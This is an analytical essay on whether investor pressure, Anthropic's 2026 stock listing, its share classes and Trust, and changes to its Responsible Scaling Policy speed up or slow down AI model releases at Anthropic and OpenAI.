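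The launch of GPT-6.2 best fits the claim that funding rounds push labs to release models sooner, out of all the events that autumn. OpenAI launched it seven weeks after holding back GPT-6.1, while the company was still looking for the rest of its $20 billion. Huxiu reports that the entrepreneur Matt Shumer, an early tester, found it almost unusable for truly complex work. Altman admitted on launch day that OpenAI had a lot to do to make its models easier to use and work with. The model accounted for 5.9% of developers' spending, compared with 23.9% for GPT-6 at the same stage.

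Competition explains the timing of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 release at least as well as a wish to please investors does. Anthropic had launched Fable 5.2 eight days before, and Google released Gemini 4 Neon the day after. The complaints about GPT-6.2 concerned how pleasant and useful it was, and none of them shows that OpenAI cut its safety tests short. The launch also didn't quickly bring in the investors OpenAI may have hoped for, since the company was still struggling to complete the round two weeks later.

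### Which cases survive the objections?

The table sets out how far each objection applies. It leaves out the June suspension, because Anthropic had no choice about it.

| Case | Did the delay advertise the model? | Were there other products to sell? | Was there a technical or computing cause? | Did an incident force it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, 2022–2023 | hardly | no | possibly | no |
| GPT-4, 2022–2023 | hardly | yes | partly | no |
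| Open-weight model, 2025 | yes, in June | yes | yes, in June | no |
| Claude Mythos, 2026 | yes | yes | probably in part | no |
| OpenAI's August pause | partly | yes | partly | largely |
| OpenAI's September pause | hardly | yes | no sign of one | yes |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | hardly | yes | possibly | only indirectly |

Anthropic's decision to hold Claude back in 2022 is a stronger example of a lab giving up sales than of one resisting pressure from investors. Anthropic had no other product to sell, but it made the decision just after a large funding round and had launched Claude by the time venture investors paid for the next one. The reverse is true of OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it made while negotiating the price of its shares but with a popular flagship on sale.

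GPT-4 and Mythos show only that a lab can raise billions without first releasing its best model, provided investors can try the model or have good reason to believe in it. The open-weight model and the two pauses add little evidence, because OpenAI either gave up few sales or was responding to an accident.

These cases may also make labs look more patient than they are. Labs usually want people to know when they hold a model back for safety, but they have strong reason to hide that investors pushed them to release one sooner. None of the delays came from a lab with only a few months of cash left and nothing else to sell. Adept, which came closer to that position than OpenAI or Anthropic, chose to stop building large models.

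## Do a stock listing, cash reserves and company rules weaken the pressure?

Anthropic's stock listing in November 2026 removed most of the deadline pressure that a private funding round can create. The company now has enough money to pay its computing bills for about two and a half years without any revenue, and its new shareholders can't outvote its founders. But a listed company has to satisfy investors every quarter, and since February 2026 Anthropic's safety rules no longer require it to stop when its safeguards fall behind. Eleven days after the listing, it postponed training its next model, and its share price rose.

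### How much money did the listing raise?

Reported totals for the listing range from $81.3 billion to $119.5 billion because they count different sales, all at $83 a share.

| Sale | Shares | Amount | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offering to the public, priced on 18 November | 980 million | $81.3 billion | $81.3 billion |
| Private sale to seven companies | 313 million | $26.0 billion | $107.3 billion |
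| Extra shares for the banks running the sale | 147 million | $12.2 billion | $119.5 billion |

When Anthropic set the price, it gave the banks 30 days to buy the extra shares (Anthropic, 2026). They had bought all of them by the time the sale closed on 20 November, according to the closing announcement (Anthropic, 2026). The seven companies in the private sale include Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Broadcom, which also supply Anthropic with chips or computing power. About $2 billion of the total went to the co-founders for shares they already owned, so the company received $117.6 billion before fees.

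Added to the $131 billion Anthropic held in June, that makes about $249 billion. Even with no revenue, the company could meet its purchase and lease payments, most of them for computing, until about spring 2029, but it would have nothing left for staff. The money covers a little over half of the payments due by the end of 2030 and 28% of the full $900.9 billion. Anthropic therefore still needs to grow quickly, but it doesn't need a successful launch in any particular month.

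The company could probably raise more money if it needed to. Stanciuc reports that large investors placed orders worth about $400 billion, almost five times the size of the public offering. A listed company can also sell more shares at the market price without spending months negotiating a new valuation, so it has less need to prepare for a single fundraising date.

### Do quarterly results replace the old deadline?

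*Going public puts Anthropic's safety mission under new pressure*, by the news site SAN, describes how a listing makes Anthropic less dependent on a few large backers such as Google and Amazon, but also brings in shareholders who may care more about profit than safety. Stein's model suggests that short-term pressure should ease because Anthropic now has years of cash, but should not disappear because it still pays staff in shares.

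The effect on a release date depends on how much revenue a launch adds to the quarter. Suppose a new model would raise Anthropic's sales by 10%. At the third-quarter level of $16.8 billion, each week of delay would cost about $130 million in sales, and six weeks would cost nearly $0.8 billion, or 4.6% of the quarter's revenue. That is very little compared with the company's cash, but it could make the company miss investors' forecasts in an otherwise good quarter. The pressure would be strongest early in a quarter, because a model launched in the last week would hardly affect that quarter's sales.

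*Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (Bernstein, 2015) gives the best evidence on how a listing changes research. Companies that list tend to differ from those that don't, so Bernstein compared US companies that filed to list and went ahead with others that filed and then withdrew. He also used the Nasdaq's movements in the two months after filing, because when the index falls, some companies withdraw for reasons unrelated to their research. This helps separate the effect of listing from the reasons for it.

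The listed companies produced about as many patents as they would have without a listing, but later patents cited theirs roughly 40% less often, a sign that the work was less important. Skilled inventors left, those who stayed became less productive, and the companies bought more technology from outside. This is good evidence that a listing can change what a company's researchers do. It doesn't show that listed companies launch products sooner or test them less, and few companies in the study can have resembled a lab with $249 billion. The departures may be the most relevant finding for Anthropic, because safety researchers who can sell their shares have less financial reason to stay.

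Investors reacted mildly to Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter. Mowshowitz estimates from prediction markets, where people bet on future events, that the news lowered Anthropic's expected value by only about 4%, because investors already knew about its trouble with rivals' models. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, though, 4% is $60 billion, almost as much as the company raised in May.

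The share price has moved much more than that since trading began. *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026) reports a first-day close of $97. (The $1.3 trillion apparently leaves out shares that Anthropic may still have to issue, which the $1.5 trillion figure includes.) The price had fallen to roughly $82 by 24 November, before rising above $110. By early December Anthropic had been listed for just over two weeks and had not yet reported a full quarter as a listed company, so nobody knows how its managers will behave when a launch might decide whether they meet a forecast.

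### The delay of 30 November

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that he wanted time to improve security and alignment, the work of making a model behave as people intend. He said no particular incident prompted the decision. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) adds that more than 100 employees were moving to safety work and that Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial".

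Reports differ on what Anthropic postponed. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes a pause in general releases, while Parekh writes that the first and largest stage of training moved from November to January. Delaying training also delays the launch, unless the company makes up the time later, possibly by shortening testing.

Investors didn't punish Anthropic for the delay. According to Parekh, its shares rose about 8% to $98.85 in early trading on the day of the announcement. But that implies an earlier price of about $91.50, already more than a tenth above the price on 24 November, and other news may have helped. The company also lost no immediate sales, because customers could buy Fable 5.2, which it had launched three weeks earlier. The delay is much weaker evidence of patience than holding back a finished model would be.

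Mowshowitz took Anthropic's S-1, published in October, to mean that the company would let outside evaluators work inside it but would slow down only if the whole industry did. A month later, after receiving the money from the listing, Anthropic slowed down alone. One would expect this timing if the need to sell shares had discouraged a delay and the listing then removed that pressure.

There are other explanations. The training was due to start in November, so there may have been no comparable step to postpone before the listing. Amodei had also called for the industry to slow down in September, when Anthropic was already preparing to list, so he didn't keep quiet for investors' sake. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company was facing growing criticism from AI safety researchers and campaigners who had once been its closest allies.

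In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the essay announcing the delay, Amodei (2026) also claims that Anthropic has repeatedly "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. Critics thought Anthropic gave up very little with the new measures. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) objects to one in particular, a promise not to use a new leading model to improve future models for the first 14 days after training it. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. The 14-day wait restricts Anthropic's own research but doesn't stop it from selling the model.

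### Who could order a delay, and who could overrule it?

Anthropic's legal form permits a delay but doesn't require one. It is a public benefit corporation, which under Delaware law must balance its shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Directors who gave up sales to test a model for longer could defend the decision on those grounds. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that this legal form might lead some investors to pay less for the shares. But it didn't keep buyers away, since Anthropic sold the shares for more than the $70 to $78 it had first proposed.

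The company's voting rules limit investors' power more directly. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that Anthropic has five classes of shares and offered only one to the public. The S-1 filed by Anthropic describes them:

- **Class A**, which the public can buy, carries one vote a share.
- **Class N**, held mainly by business partners such as those in the private sale, normally carries no votes.
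- **Class T** belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company. It lets the Trust elect and remove a majority of the directors.
- **Class F** is a single share controlled by the seven co-founders. It gives them 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other directors.
- **Class E** gives employees other than the co-founders a vote on a few matters.

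Classes T, F and E carry no right to profits. The Trust gained its board majority only in April 2026, as the business ethics professor Ewan Kingston notes in an online discussion of its powers.

Decisions about individual models start with management. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), its voluntary rules for catastrophic risks, the company publishes a risk report every three to six months. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether the report is adequate and whether development and release can go ahead. They then inform the board and the Trust.

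The board and the Trust must both approve the report if Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its models add little danger because rivals' models are dangerous anyway, which is the excuse a company in a race is most likely to use. But the reports don't accompany each launch, and Anthropic launched a flagship about every two months in early 2026, so a model can go on sale between reports. If that model is much more capable than earlier ones, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis of its risks, but the policy doesn't say that the board or the Trust must approve that analysis.

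| Who | Power over a launch | Who could overrule them |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | decide whether to train or release a model | the board |
| Board | can order a delay or replace the chief executive | the Trust, by replacing most of the directors |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | can replace most directors and must approve some risk reports | founders and employees together, according to Mowshowitz |
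| Public shareholders | can vote or sell their shares | the founders, who can outvote them |

Investors had more power before the listing. According to a Harvard Law paper described in Fortune (2026), a large enough majority of Anthropic's investors could end the Trust's role. Now founders and employees, rather than investors, seem able to overrule the Trust. This protects a delayed release from impatient shareholders, but employees whose pay includes shares also benefit from a high share price.

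Mowshowitz expects the founders to run Anthropic for as long as enough of them stay, and the Trust to take over after that. He thinks the trustees look more like a good general board than a body of AI safety specialists. Much therefore depends on whether Amodei and his colleagues want to delay a release. They have the votes to ignore investors for years, and an investor who objects can do little except sell.

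### What Anthropic told investors about safety

Anthropic warned prospective shareholders at length about the dangers of AI. Its filing devotes 93 of 335 pages to risks, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). The company wrote that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

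One risk listed in Anthropic's filing, that its models might improve too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place, bears directly on release dates. The company warned that this could lead to accidents, government intervention and damage to its reputation. By presenting weak safety as a threat to the business, it gave shareholders a financial reason to accept a delay. Anthropic also states on the filing's cover that it must weigh shareholders' financial interests against its public purpose, so investors have had notice that safety work may slow a launch.

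Mowshowitz was less reassured. He thinks Anthropic played down both the dangers and its willingness to pay for safety because it wanted to look like a normal company. He describes its main business plan as using AI to build better AI, and reports that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. Investors who bought shares because of that plan would have reason to object to a long pause, though the voting rules give them little power to prevent one.

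### The promise to pause that Anthropic dropped

Company rules can counter the pressure to release if they force managers to wait even when waiting hurts the business. Anthropic had such a rule in earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, where it promised not to train or release a model without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced that promise on 24 February, twelve days after the company announced its $30 billion round.

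The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also introduced the regular risk reports and a public list of safety goals, which Anthropic grades itself on but doesn't treat as firm commitments. In a post explaining the change, Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons:

- Tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. In biology, models passed most of the quick tests, while longer studies gave unclear results and took so long that stronger models were available by the end.
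- Governments had been slow to act, and US politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth.
- Some of the safeguards needed for future models might be impossible for one company. The research organisation RAND had judged the highest level of security against theft "currently not possible".

In the policy itself, Anthropic added that if careful companies stopped while others went on, the least careful ones would set the pace.

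*Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, on the site Tech Trenches, gives the critics' reading. It argues that the promise to pause was the only part of the original policy that really bound the company, and notes that Anthropic was worth about $4 billion when it made that promise. By February 2026 it was worth $380 billion. The cost of keeping the promise was rising. At February's revenue run rate, a three-month delay to a model that would add 10% to revenue would have cost $350 million. By May, the same delay would have cost $1.2 billion.

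The twelve-day gap doesn't show that investors asked for the change. They had already agreed to pay while the old promise was in force, so Anthropic didn't need to drop it to raise the $30 billion. But Anthropic must have been working on such a thorough rewrite during the negotiations, and some investors may have known what was coming. The company also had another round and a listing ahead of it, and a promise to stop selling new models at some unknown point would have been hard to explain to public shareholders. Its stated reasons concern competitors, governments and the limits of testing, and no published evidence contradicts them.

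Whatever the motive, the change removed a useful source of delay. Anthropic acknowledged in the same post that the old policy had led it to build stronger safeguards by making them a condition of launching a model. The list of goals is meant to have a similar effect, but missing a goal doesn't stop a launch. Anthropic concedes in version 3.4 that work on these goals can be "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities".

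Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy took effect in July and was still current on 2 December (Anthropic, 2026). Its firm promises to delay apply only to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost or double the pace of AI progress. The promises also depend on what competitors are doing.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
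| It has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clearly no rival is close | delay as long as needed to make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, while its lead lasts |
| All rivals with such models can show that they have contained the risk | match or exceed their safety, and delay until it does |
| A rival adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | make a serious effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
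| A careless rival is close behind or ahead | no specific promise |

The last row describes the situation in which a lab has the most reason to hurry. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider pausing" even where no specific promise applies, and in April it amended the policy to make clear that it might do so. The November delay suggests Anthropic meant it. But a safety researcher who wants three more weeks now has to persuade managers that waiting is worthwhile, whereas under the old policy managers had to show that the safeguards were good enough.

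### OpenAI's postponed listing

OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026, the same month as Anthropic, but it postponed the listing to 2027, so it still depends on private investors. This may also delay Amazon's remaining $35 billion, which would cover about nine months of OpenAI's spending at its 2026 rate.

OpenAI delayed its stock listing partly because of safety concerns, so this is another case of the company putting off raising money it could use. The delay spares it quarterly reports during a difficult period, but investors in its private round can now compare every offer with Anthropic's daily share price.

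A difficult listing could also weaken OpenAI's safeguards. State attorneys general approved its restructuring in October 2025 under an agreement with the company. A critic told Fortune that if OpenAI's structure made it hard to list at a reasonable valuation, he wouldn't be surprised to see the company ask to change that agreement.
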